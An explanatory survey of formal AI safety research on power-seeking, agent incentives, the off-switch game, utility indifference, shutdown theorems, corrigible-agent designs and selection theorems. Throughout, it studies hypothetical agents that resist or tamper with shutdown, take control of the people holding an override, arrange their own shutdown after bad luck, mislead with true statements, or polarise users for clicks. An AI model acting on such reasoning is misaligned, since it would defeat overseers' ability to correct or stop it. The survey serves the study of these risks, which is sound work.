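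Gallow complained that some definitions of power make its value trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is worth having in the same sense as free birthday candles. Tarsney admits that the proofs are elementary, at least for the definitions without relabelling, but points out that they also imply that an agent that would certainly choose the more powerful of two positions will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to get it.

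The definitions also cover several of Bostrom's items. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore it. The parcel robot can act just as it would have if it couldn't see its gauge. Tarsney finds the case for resources weaker, because it assumes that resources help with every goal.

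Real options rarely stand in any of these relations, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no better definition will fix this. Suppose there are three outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

| Agent | Expected utility of striking one out | Expected utility of raising one |
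|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (utilities 1, 1 and 0) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please (utilities 1, 0 and 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An easily pleased agent prefers the option that protects it against the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent prefers a better chance of the one good outcome. If we don't know which type is more common, we can't say which option a random agent would probably choose. Any ranking that puts one option above the other will therefore be wrong for some distributions of goals, so a complete ranking of options by power can't predict what random agents do in every case.

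The problem is smaller when an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be worth more to an expected-utility maximiser, even one that is easy to please. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available probabilities change expected utility only slightly. An agent whose other prospects are poor might take large risks to get it. If future AI systems have many rivals, as even the most powerful people do now, we can infer much less about them from this result.

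Tarsney accepts that agents with random goals tend to choose power where the options can be ranked, but disputes how often they can be. Tarsney leaves open whether the goals of real AI systems are anything like random, and when one agent's gain is another's loss. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping that anyone proposed, each of them has absolute power over the order. Agents that want different things and won't give way can't all have that power.

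### From seeking power to seizing it

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help with many goals. The second is that many agents are likely to pursue them. The third, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that existential risk from power-seeking depends on the third claim and that no leading argument establishes it. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people and the law.

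Thorstad considers an informal argument that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that their goals will differ from what people want. Even liking green tea slightly too much would count as misalignment, so the argument depends on a much more extreme failure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes one in which a machine told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already well behind the best, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real opportunities. It does show that a system can learn from text which side effects people would object to, so its goals need not be as crude as its instructions.

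Thorstad mainly criticizes the work of Turner and colleagues, partly for proving theorems about the wrong claim. Their theorems are about agents that keep their options open and avoid shutdown. This helps explain why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would also do better by staying switched on.

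Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions from rearranged rewards. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would behave terribly if the two numbers were swapped. But the person's upbringing made the swapped values very unlikely, and adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes doesn't make them more likely. The same goes for an AI if its training shapes its values at all well. Turner and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that designers try to choose good rewards, so the rearrangements are not equally likely in practice. But they think it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't make harmful power-seeking optimal, though the theorem doesn't show how hard.

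Thorstad's Dreamland example is the most damaging objection to the count itself. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then neutralise a dangerous agent by giving it access to Dreamland. A sophisticated agent might regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but in that case the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to whether the agent will choose it.

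The example of the two doors has the same weakness. Someone could describe outcome A as 99 outcomes that differ only in the position of a speck of dust. The share of assignments that favour the first door would then rise from a third to 99 out of 101, although nothing behind the door had changed. A defender can reply, it seems rightly, that hardly any realistic goal depends on a speck of dust. But that reply relies on information about which goals are likely, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to require so little of that information.

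Thorstad may ask for more than the argument for existential risk requires. The version Thorstad takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes the premise that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, which could be true even if most agents would not seek power. Tarsney writes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". Someone who relies on the weaker premise still has to explain why particular systems would have goals that lead them to seek power and would think a takeover worth the risk. That explanation will have to draw on how people train the systems and what opportunities they get.

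## When does an agent have an incentive to influence something, including its off switch?

Theorems about power-seeking cover a range of goals at once, but someone building a particular system usually knows what its reward will be and wants to know what the system will have an incentive to interfere with. Designers can often work this out before training by drawing a causal influence diagram, a map of which things in a decision problem affect which others.

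### Reading incentives from a diagram

A decision node in the diagram is a choice the agent makes, and a utility node is something it tries to maximise. Every other variable is a chance node. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it chooses. Arrows never form a loop, so a quantity that changes over time needs a separate node for each time.

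For the parcel robot, a chain of arrows runs from the morning's charge through the gauge, the decision and the charge at departure to the value of the delivery. Another arrow runs directly from the morning's charge to the charge at departure. Everitt and colleagues define several kinds of incentive and prove a test for each that uses only the arrows.

| Incentive | Definition | Test on the diagram |
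|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better if it observed the variable before choosing | Add an arrow from the variable to the decision. Would the variable still say anything about the utility to someone who knew the decision and the agent's other observations? |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy responds to the variable | Delete the arrows from observations that fail the test above. Does a path still lead from the variable to the decision? |
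| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's influence on the variable affects how much utility it gets | Does a path lead from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node? |

The robot's charge at departure passes the last test. The morning's charge doesn't, because nothing the robot decides can change it.

A variable can have a response incentive without having value of information, or the reverse. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade. Race has no value of information, because adding it to the program's inputs wouldn't improve a prediction already based on the school. But it does have a response incentive, because a different race could have meant a different school and so a different prediction. If the university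 hides the school from the program, race loses its response incentive and gains value of information.

If a diagram lacks the path a test requires, the incentive is absent whatever the probabilities and utilities are. If the path is present, some probabilities and utilities would create the incentive, though the actual ones may not. The tests don't measure how strong an incentive is, and they are only as reliable as the designer's knowledge of which arrows belong in the diagram. Still, they apply to any optimal policy, however the machine computes it.

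### A recommender that changes opinions

Everitt and colleagues also consider a program that picks a series of posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions, so one path from the decision to the utility runs through opinions.

Suppose a balanced series leaves the user's opinions alone and gets clicks on 30% of its posts. A polarising series would get only 20% from the user as they are now, but it makes them angrier, and the angry user clicks on 50%. The program will choose the polarising series. To check for a control incentive, we keep the polarising posts but imagine that the user has the opinions the balanced series would have left. Clicks fall from 50% to 20%, so the program does gain by influencing opinions. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

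E[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

where U is the utility, and U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> is what it would be if the variable X took the value that some decision d would have given it, with everything else about the policy's choice unchanged.

The designers can remove the incentive by rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of what the original user would click on. This removes the arrow from opinions to utility. The balanced series scores 30% and the polarising one 20%, so the program chooses the balanced series.

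The redesign lowers the company's real click rate by 20 percentage points. It also needs a predictor that hasn't learned the effect of earlier posts on opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts offered one at a time. The redesign removes the program's incentive to change opinions, but the program can still change them as a side effect. If the user, with their original opinions, would have clicked on 35% of the polarising posts, the program would still choose those posts and the user would still get angrier.

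### The off-switch game

An off switch fits the same pattern. If a robot is rewarded for working, a path runs from its decision to whether someone switches it off, and from there to its reward. The designers want the robot to respond to the switch without trying to control it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) keeps that path but changes the goal. The robot's goal is to do whatever is good for a particular human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

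Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting wins because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Writing U for the action's value, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

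Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

which is the smaller of 6 and 4 here. It is never negative if the human is rational, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be good and could be bad. The reasoning is the same as for the robot's gauge, since free information about the right choice can't hurt.

The result depends on the human being right. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10. When p is at least one half, the robot therefore prefers to wait only if

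e < 1 − p

The robot defers only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. With p = 0.6, it defers to a human who errs less than 40% of the time. With p = 0.99, even a 5% error rate is too high, because waiting is worth 9.4 and acting is worth 9.8. A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing from waiting, so any chance of human error is enough to make it bypass the switch.

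Sometimes a robot is right to bypass the human. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. But a badly mistaken robot may be just as confident as a correct one. Making every robot very unsure wouldn't fix this, because in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

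Later work relaxes the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. Giving the human more information can then make the robot less willing to wait, partly because the human learns something from the robot's offer to wait.

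A harder problem is that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that must maximise people's internal satisfaction but doesn't know what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better. If its programmers objected to the whole idea, it would still resist being switched off, because it is uncertain only about how to satisfy people, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn what the human wants might disable the switch, learn that way, and then decide for itself.

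An agent with a good goal can still have an incentive to interfere with its off switch. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent whose goal really is human welfare and which sees no value in being corrected. Killing everyone would defeat its goal, but taking control of the few people who can override it would harm almost nobody. Suppose ten people hold the override in a population of a million. Even if the agent ruined all ten lives, total welfare would fall by only about 0.001%, so the agent would gain if this prevented a larger loss. This calculation assumes that welfare adds up across people and that only those ten are harmed. Clark concedes that an incentive of unknown strength doesn't predict what an agent will do, and that the conclusion reverses for an agent that is properly uncertain about its goal.

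### Paying an agent not to care

Utility indifference is meant to protect the off switch without relying on uncertainty. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would try to control the detonator or the person, so Armstrong looks for a way to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happens.

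Soares and colleagues applied the idea to the 2014 agenda's toy problem, an agent that obeys a shutdown button without trying to prevent or cause a press. They also want the agent to build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise to do its normal job. They give it one utility function for normal work, U<sub>N</sub>, and another that rewards shutting down, U<sub>S</sub>. If shutdown is worth less to the agent than work, it has a reason to guard the button, and if shutdown is worth more, it has a reason to get someone to press it. So they add a correction that depends on the agent's earlier action, a:

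f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a]

The agent gets U<sub>N</sub>, its utility for working, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets U<sub>S</sub>, its utility for shutting down, plus a correction f(a). Suppose it expects 80 from working and 10 from shutting down. The correction is then 70, so the agent expects 80 either way and has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. After a press, the correction is fixed, so the agent can gain only by shutting down properly.

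However, the correction also compensates the agent for making its own shutdown more harmful. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If it includes a shutdown routine for the machines, it expects 80 from work and 10 from shutdown. If it leaves the routine out, it saves a little time and expects 80.01 from work, but −1,000 from shutdown, because the machines would keep running. The correction rises to 1,080.01, so the agent expects 80.01 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it leaves the routine out.

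The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads it to "manage the news" by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad luck. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent gets utility 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can build a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people will press the button.

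Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second fault. The first seemed harder to fix, because compensation for lost utility is central to the method. They also noted that nobody had defined "shut down" for an agent halfway through putting up a building.

### Thornley's theorems

These problems might be due to a poor choice of utility function. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves more general results, which also cover many agents that don't maximise expected utility.

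Thornley's agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose these options lead to a press with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 90%. The First Theorem implies that the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed. The theorem's conditions seem mild. For example, the agent has transitive preferences, prefers better outcomes to be more probable, and doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button.

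The agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference between the two outcomes, but the Second Theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one of them. For example, if it is indifferent between shutting down and a day's work worth 80, it will prefer a day's work worth 81 to shutting down. By the Third Theorem, an agent patient enough to be useful will give up some value now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

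Thornley treats the theorems as a guide to design. Any agent that leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the conditions, so researchers can look for conditions that a useful agent could safely violate. A quick review found no clear candidate.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the First Theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something foul it found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also mind ignoring the request. Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that agents would resist an urgent, well-explained request. But this objection depends on the agent caring about people and trusting their judgement, as in the off-switch game, and people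 want a shutdown button largely for agents that lack those qualities.

### Agents that don't compare long lives with short ones

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to drop the condition of complete preferences by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent prefers two coins to one in a short trajectory, and nine coins to five in a long one, but has no preference between any short trajectory and any long one.

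This lack of preference must be a preferential gap rather than indifference, so adding a small bonus to one option doesn't create a preference. If the agent were indifferent between two coins in a short life and nine in a long one, and also between two in a short life and five in a long one, transitivity would make it indifferent between nine and five in a long life, but it prefers nine.

Thornley proves that these preferences, together with some other conditions, make the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each lifespan is. Suppose resisting shutdown costs one coin however long the agent lasts. Resisting then leaves it worse off whether its life is short or long, so it doesn't resist, even if resisting would almost guarantee a long life.

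Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents this way with a reward that penalises them for repeatedly choosing the same length. On small grids where agents collect coins and can press a button to delay shutdown, they measure "neutrality" by

−Σ<sub>l</sub> P(l) · log<sub>2</sub> P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l. The score is highest when all lengths are equally likely, and is then 1 if there are two. "Usefulness" is the average share of the best possible haul that the agent collects for the length it gets. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

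Thorstad argues that this safety makes the agent perform much worse. If a short life offers one coin and a long one offers two, an ordinary agent presses the delay button every time and collects two. The neutral agent presses it half of the time and averages 1.5, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness. If the long life offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 instead of 100. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they would be richer if they hadn't paid their taxes.

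The comparison is apt, but the agent won't give anything up to resist shutdown because it ignores its influence over its own lifespan. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The protection is also limited, since a neutral agent in the grids still delays shutdown about half the time when it gives up nothing by doing so.

### Ranking obedience above the task

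*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps utility maximisation but gives the agent several scores. Nayebi first proves that no single reward, summed over time, can meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every problem of a certain kind. In these problems, the agent can switch itself off for a reward of zero, rewire its reward to a constant higher than anything it could otherwise earn, or enter catastrophic states that the reward wrongly counts as good.

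Nayebi's agent has five scores, listed here from the most heavily weighted to the least.

| Score | What raises or protects it |
|---|---|
| Deference | Proposing an action and waiting for the human |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before |
| Truthfulness | Saying only things that are true |
| Caution | Leaving other goals as achievable as before |
| Task | Doing the job |

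The weighted total is still one number, so the protection comes from what the first four scores measure and their weights. Deference scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission. Suppose deference has a weight of 50, the task has a weight of 1, and the task score ranges from −10 to 10. Acting without permission instead of waiting then lowers the total by 100 points, while the task can raise it by at most 20. With suitable weights, Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game every optimal policy waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids side effects, then does the task as well as those constraints allow.

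This agent waits even when it is 99% sure and the human errs 5% of the time, so it avoids the weakness of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot. But it would also defer to the toddler. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, and guarantees benefit only if the human reliably stops actions with negative expected value.

Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 against adding penalties for deception, because an agent that still gains by deceiving people will look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. Nayebi's truthfulness score seems open to this problem. It measures whether each sentence is true, so an agent that wants permission could choose true sentences that mislead. The agent's message can still affect its task score through the human's answer.

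Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to scores that a machine has learned imperfectly, but the conditions are very restrictive. The proof requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus the most the task can contribute, and γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, which is in turn less than M/4, because the three weights above it are larger. So

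2Mγ/(1 − γ) < M/4

which means that γ must be less than 1/9. An agent like that barely plans ahead. Even with γ = 0.1, the bound on the chance of a violation over ten rounds multiplies the learning errors by a factor of more than a billion, so it guarantees something only if those errors are almost zero. Thornley's Third Theorem also found that patience makes an agent harder to keep under control.

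Nayebi also asks whether inspectors could check if an agent that someone has tampered with will ever break the rules. No program can do this for every agent and every environment, because it would also solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. For any program, someone could build an agent that runs it and breaks the rules only after the program stops. Predicting whether that agent will ever break the rules means predicting whether the program will ever stop. Inspectors can still check an agent efficiently over a fixed number of steps, but an agent that passes could break the rules on the next step.

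## What must an agent contain in order to perform well?

People can't be sure what an agent will do next just from watching it for a while, but they could predict more if they knew how it chose its actions. *Behavior versus structure*, a page on the wiki of Altair's group Dovetail, points out that a system may act like an agent on some inputs and not on others, whereas a system built like an agent will keep acting like one. Some researchers therefore try to prove that any agent that performs well enough must have a certain internal property. These results are called "selection theorems", a name from Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021).

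The hardest target is the agent structure problem, which Scott Garrabrant, quoted in Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), summarizes as "does agent-like behavior imply agent-like architecture?" Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, wants a theorem showing that a system very probably contains a world model and a search process if it robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. Here, a search process takes any of a wide range of problems and returns a plan that solves it, and it interacts with the rest of the system only through those problems and plans. Altair adds a third part, a representation of the agent's values.

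### Lookup tables and tangled agents

The parcel robot needs none of these parts. Its best policy is to recharge when the gauge reads low and go otherwise, which fits in a table with two rows. In principle, a table with one row for each sequence of observations can reproduce any behaviour over a limited time, but the number of rows grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. If the robot's action depended on its last 30 gauge readings, the table would need more than a billion rows.

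Altair suggests excluding lookup tables by limiting the length of the agent's program, or by testing it in more environments than a table could cover. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post from a fellowship that Altair ran, calculates how long a table must be. If N inputs and their N outputs are all different, a table takes at least 2N · log<sub>2</sub>(2N) bits. If a black box runs a program of a million bits and gives the right output for 31,400 such inputs, the program can't be a lookup table, because the table would take slightly more than a million bits.

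The post calls this a very weak selection theorem, which is a fair description because the theorem doesn't identify what the box is doing. Short programs can also do well without being agents. In Altair's example, a program that always follows the left-hand wall will get through any maze without loops. The tests have to be varied enough that simple rules like this fail.

Wentworth's requirement of robustness has a similar purpose. Alex Flint, commenting on Wentworth's post, imagined a program that waits a day and then takes over thousands of computers through a security flaw. It has a large effect on distant parts of the world without having a world model or making plans. Another commenter replied that the program works only until someone fixes the flaw, while a real planner would then look for another one.

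Flint's other example is harder to dismiss. An agent could start with a rough plan, draw many possible models of the world at random, and score each by how well it fits the evidence. It would then adjust the plan to do better across all the models, giving more weight to those that fit, and repeat the process. The resulting plan would be much the same as that of an agent that first formed its beliefs about the world and then planned, yet nothing in the agent's memory would represent its overall beliefs. Flint notes that this method generally takes more computation, and would like to see a proof that the most efficient agents keep modelling and planning separate. Nobody has such a proof, and Altair wrote in 2024 that there was not yet even a conjecture, because the main terms still lacked definitions.

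### Good regulators and the information they need

An older line of work tries to show that successful control requires a model. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published what became known as the good regulator theorem. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) credits their paper with the classic claim that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it.

The proof supports much less than this. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem as a result about regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. The simplest such regulator must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, which here means little more than that it takes one definite action for each state of the system. Suppose a heating system has a setting that brings a room to 20° from any starting temperature. A regulator that always uses that setting is optimal, and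 no regulator is simpler. By the theorem's standard it is a model of the room, even though it does the same thing at every temperature.

Control theory has a stricter result called the internal model principle. Under certain conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a working copy of the process that generates them. For example, a controller that cancels a steady sway must be able to produce the same rhythm itself. The principle applies only to perfect control of specific kinds of signal.

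*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for agents that sense only part of their surroundings. Whenever such an agent can do its job, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs that it updates as observations come in. As with Dennett's intentional stance, the beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation. Wentworth gives results like the good regulator theorem "zero credit" towards the agent structure problem, because they are about how a system behaves, not how it is built.

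In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999), Touchette and Lloyd connect control to information that the controller must actually have. They measure control by how much it reduces uncertainty about the state of a system, X:

ΔH<sub>closed</sub> ≤ ΔH<sub>open</sub> + I(X; C)

The left-hand side is the reduction, in bits, that a controller C can achieve when it senses the system. ΔH<sub>open</sub> is the largest reduction possible without sensing, and I(X; C) is the information the controller has about the state.

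Suppose a dial is equally likely to point to any of eight positions, which is three bits of uncertainty, and a controller can turn it by any number of positions. A blind turn leaves all eight positions equally likely. A controller that knows which half of the dial the pointer is in has one bit of information. It can turn the dial halfway round whenever the pointer is in the wrong half, leaving four possible positions. To leave the dial in one known position, it needs all three bits. If the dial also had a reset button, a controller could do this with no information, which is how the regulator with the fixed setting succeeds.

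This bound applies to any controller. But the information is only about the system's present state, and a sensor can supply that. A thermostat gets the temperature from its thermometer, but it has no information about what would happen if it acted differently.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a model of the consequences of its actions. They define this world model as an estimate of the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action.

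Their environment has a finite number of states, and its rules don't change. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. They build goals from simple steps, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually. Steps can form a sequence, and a goal can offer a choice between sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

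The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Regret is the shortfall of an agent's result from the best achievable result, and Richens and colleagues limit it by requiring, for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

The proof works by giving the agent goals that force it to choose between two predictions. Suppose an observer wants to know how often the parcel robot reaches the office when it sets off on a low battery. The true figure is 40%. The observer tells the robot to make ten such trips and to achieve either "at most r of them succeed" or "more than r of them succeed". The robot must commit to one of these with its first move, turning left for "at most" and right for "more than".

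| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 83% | More than r |
| 3 | 38% | 62% | More than r |
| 4 | 63% | 37% | At most r |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | At most r |

As the observer raises r from 0 to 10, an optimal robot switches from right to left at r = 4. The observer can infer from this, without watching any trips, that the success rate is between about 35% and 45%. With 100 trips, the robot would switch at 40, which narrows the range to 39.5% to 40.5%. The observer can complete the model by doing the same for every other state and action.

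A robot that only has to do half as well as the best possible robot could turn either way at r = 3 and r = 4, because the worse choice there still succeeds more than half as often as the better one. At 2 and 5 it has to choose correctly, so the observer still learns roughly where the switch is. In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ the observer's estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

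For P = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7 percentage points at a depth of 101, and 0.7 points at a depth of 10,001. At the greater depth, even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must have a model accurate to about 2 points. But an agent can meet the requirement and still be badly wrong about something that happens once in ten thousand trips, because the allowed error can be many times larger than the probability of a rare event.

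One-step goals don't require a model. If the robot has to be in the lift after its next move, it needs to know which move is most likely to get it there, but not how likely that is. The right choice is the same whether its two moves work 90% and 80% of the time or 9% and 8%. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't infer any useful limits on the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals like this.

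One objection is that the goals in the proof test knowledge of probabilities, so it is unsurprising that an agent needs that knowledge to achieve them. Few real jobs involve choosing between "at most four" and "more than four". Richens and colleagues reply that many other sets of goals would probably work as well. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, supports them with a simpler set, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. A robot with a 40% success rate should choose the goal of one failure over one success, but one success over two failures in a row, which have a probability of 36%. An observer can infer from those two choices that the robot's success rate is between 38% and 50%. These goals are more natural than counting trips, but the agent still has to compare probabilities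 that most tasks would never require it to compare.

A vast lookup table that listed a good first move for every goal would also meet the theorem's requirement. An observer could recover the same world model from the table, so in this sense the table contains a world model too. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their result therefore falls short of the separate world model and search process that Wentworth asked for. Wentworth also rules out solutions that assume the agent can see everything.

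### Bets and memory

The guarantee from Richens and colleagues requires the agent to do reasonably well on every goal, but when they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed some goals completely. The models recovered from these agents were still fairly accurate, which suggested that good average performance might be enough.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that it is, and extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their environment. Every test is a bet on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. If the event's probability differs from one half by m, and the agent picks the worse side of the bet with probability w, then

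regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

For an event that is 90% likely, m is 0.4 and an agent that always bets the wrong way has a regret of 0.89. For an event that is 51% likely, its regret is only 0.04. An agent with low regret therefore rarely gets the clear cases wrong, but it may still often get the close ones wrong.

Allowing failures weakens the guarantee. Richens and colleagues' error limit shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, even for a poor agent. Nayebi's limit never falls below the agent's average regret, because the agent's failures might all involve the same few parts of the environment.

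An agent that can't see everything may have to remember what it saw earlier. Suppose the parcel robot passes a notice board that says the lift is in service half of the time and out of service the other half. When the robot reaches the lift, the closed doors look the same in both cases, and it has to bet on whether the lift will come within a minute. The chance is 90% if the board showed the lift in service and 10% if it didn't.

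A robot that remembers the board bets yes in one case and no in the other, and wins 90% of its bets. A robot whose memory merges the two cases has to bet the same way in both. If it always bets yes, it wins 90% of the time after one notice and 10% after the other, which averages 50%. Always betting no or tossing a coin also gives 50%, so this robot's regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44.

Nayebi uses this to derive a limit on forgetting. If, in a fraction f of the tests, an agent's memory merges cases that call for opposite bets, each at least this clear, then its average regret is at least 0.44f. An agent with an average regret of 2% can therefore merge such cases in at most 4.5% of the tests. The limit holds for any form of memory, such as a network's internal state or a text file.

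Bets at even odds show only whether an event is more or less likely than 50%. The robot should bet that the lift will come whether the chance is 60% or 90%, and Nayebi proves that in general no number of such bets can recover the exact probabilities. Recovering them is possible if the agent can choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries, whose chances run from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points, the robot should prefer a bet on the lift to nine of them if the lift is 90% likely to come, and to six if it is 60% likely.

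Cifuentes also covers agents that see only part of their environment, but defines their goals in terms of the hidden states. Oddly, this means that even an agent that sees the same thing everywhere must know how the world works to do well. Cifuentes explains this by noting that the goals have no deadline, so after choosing its first move the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may achieve its goal without noticing. If the goals were about what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal and know nothing. Nayebi's tests are about observations, so they avoid this problem, but they guarantee only the predictions they test.

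In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026), Nayebi draws a further conclusion about conditions that affect many tasks at once, using the example of an animal that has just seen a predator. The danger should change both where the animal looks for food and which way it goes home, even when the predator is out of sight. Nayebi compares a lasting internal estimate of danger to a basic ingredient of emotion. The theorem requires the animal's memory to preserve the difference between danger and safety wherever that difference reverses a clear choice, but this information could be spread across the whole memory rather than held in one "danger" signal that influences everything.

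### Must two competent agents share concepts?

If agents must keep certain information to perform well, two good agents might have to divide up the world in the same way. Nayebi proves that they must if their regret on the same tests approaches zero and neither remembers more than the clear bets require. Their memory states then correspond one to one. For example, one robot might store the notice about the lift as a 0 or a 1 and another as a high or low voltage, but a two-entry dictionary would translate between them.

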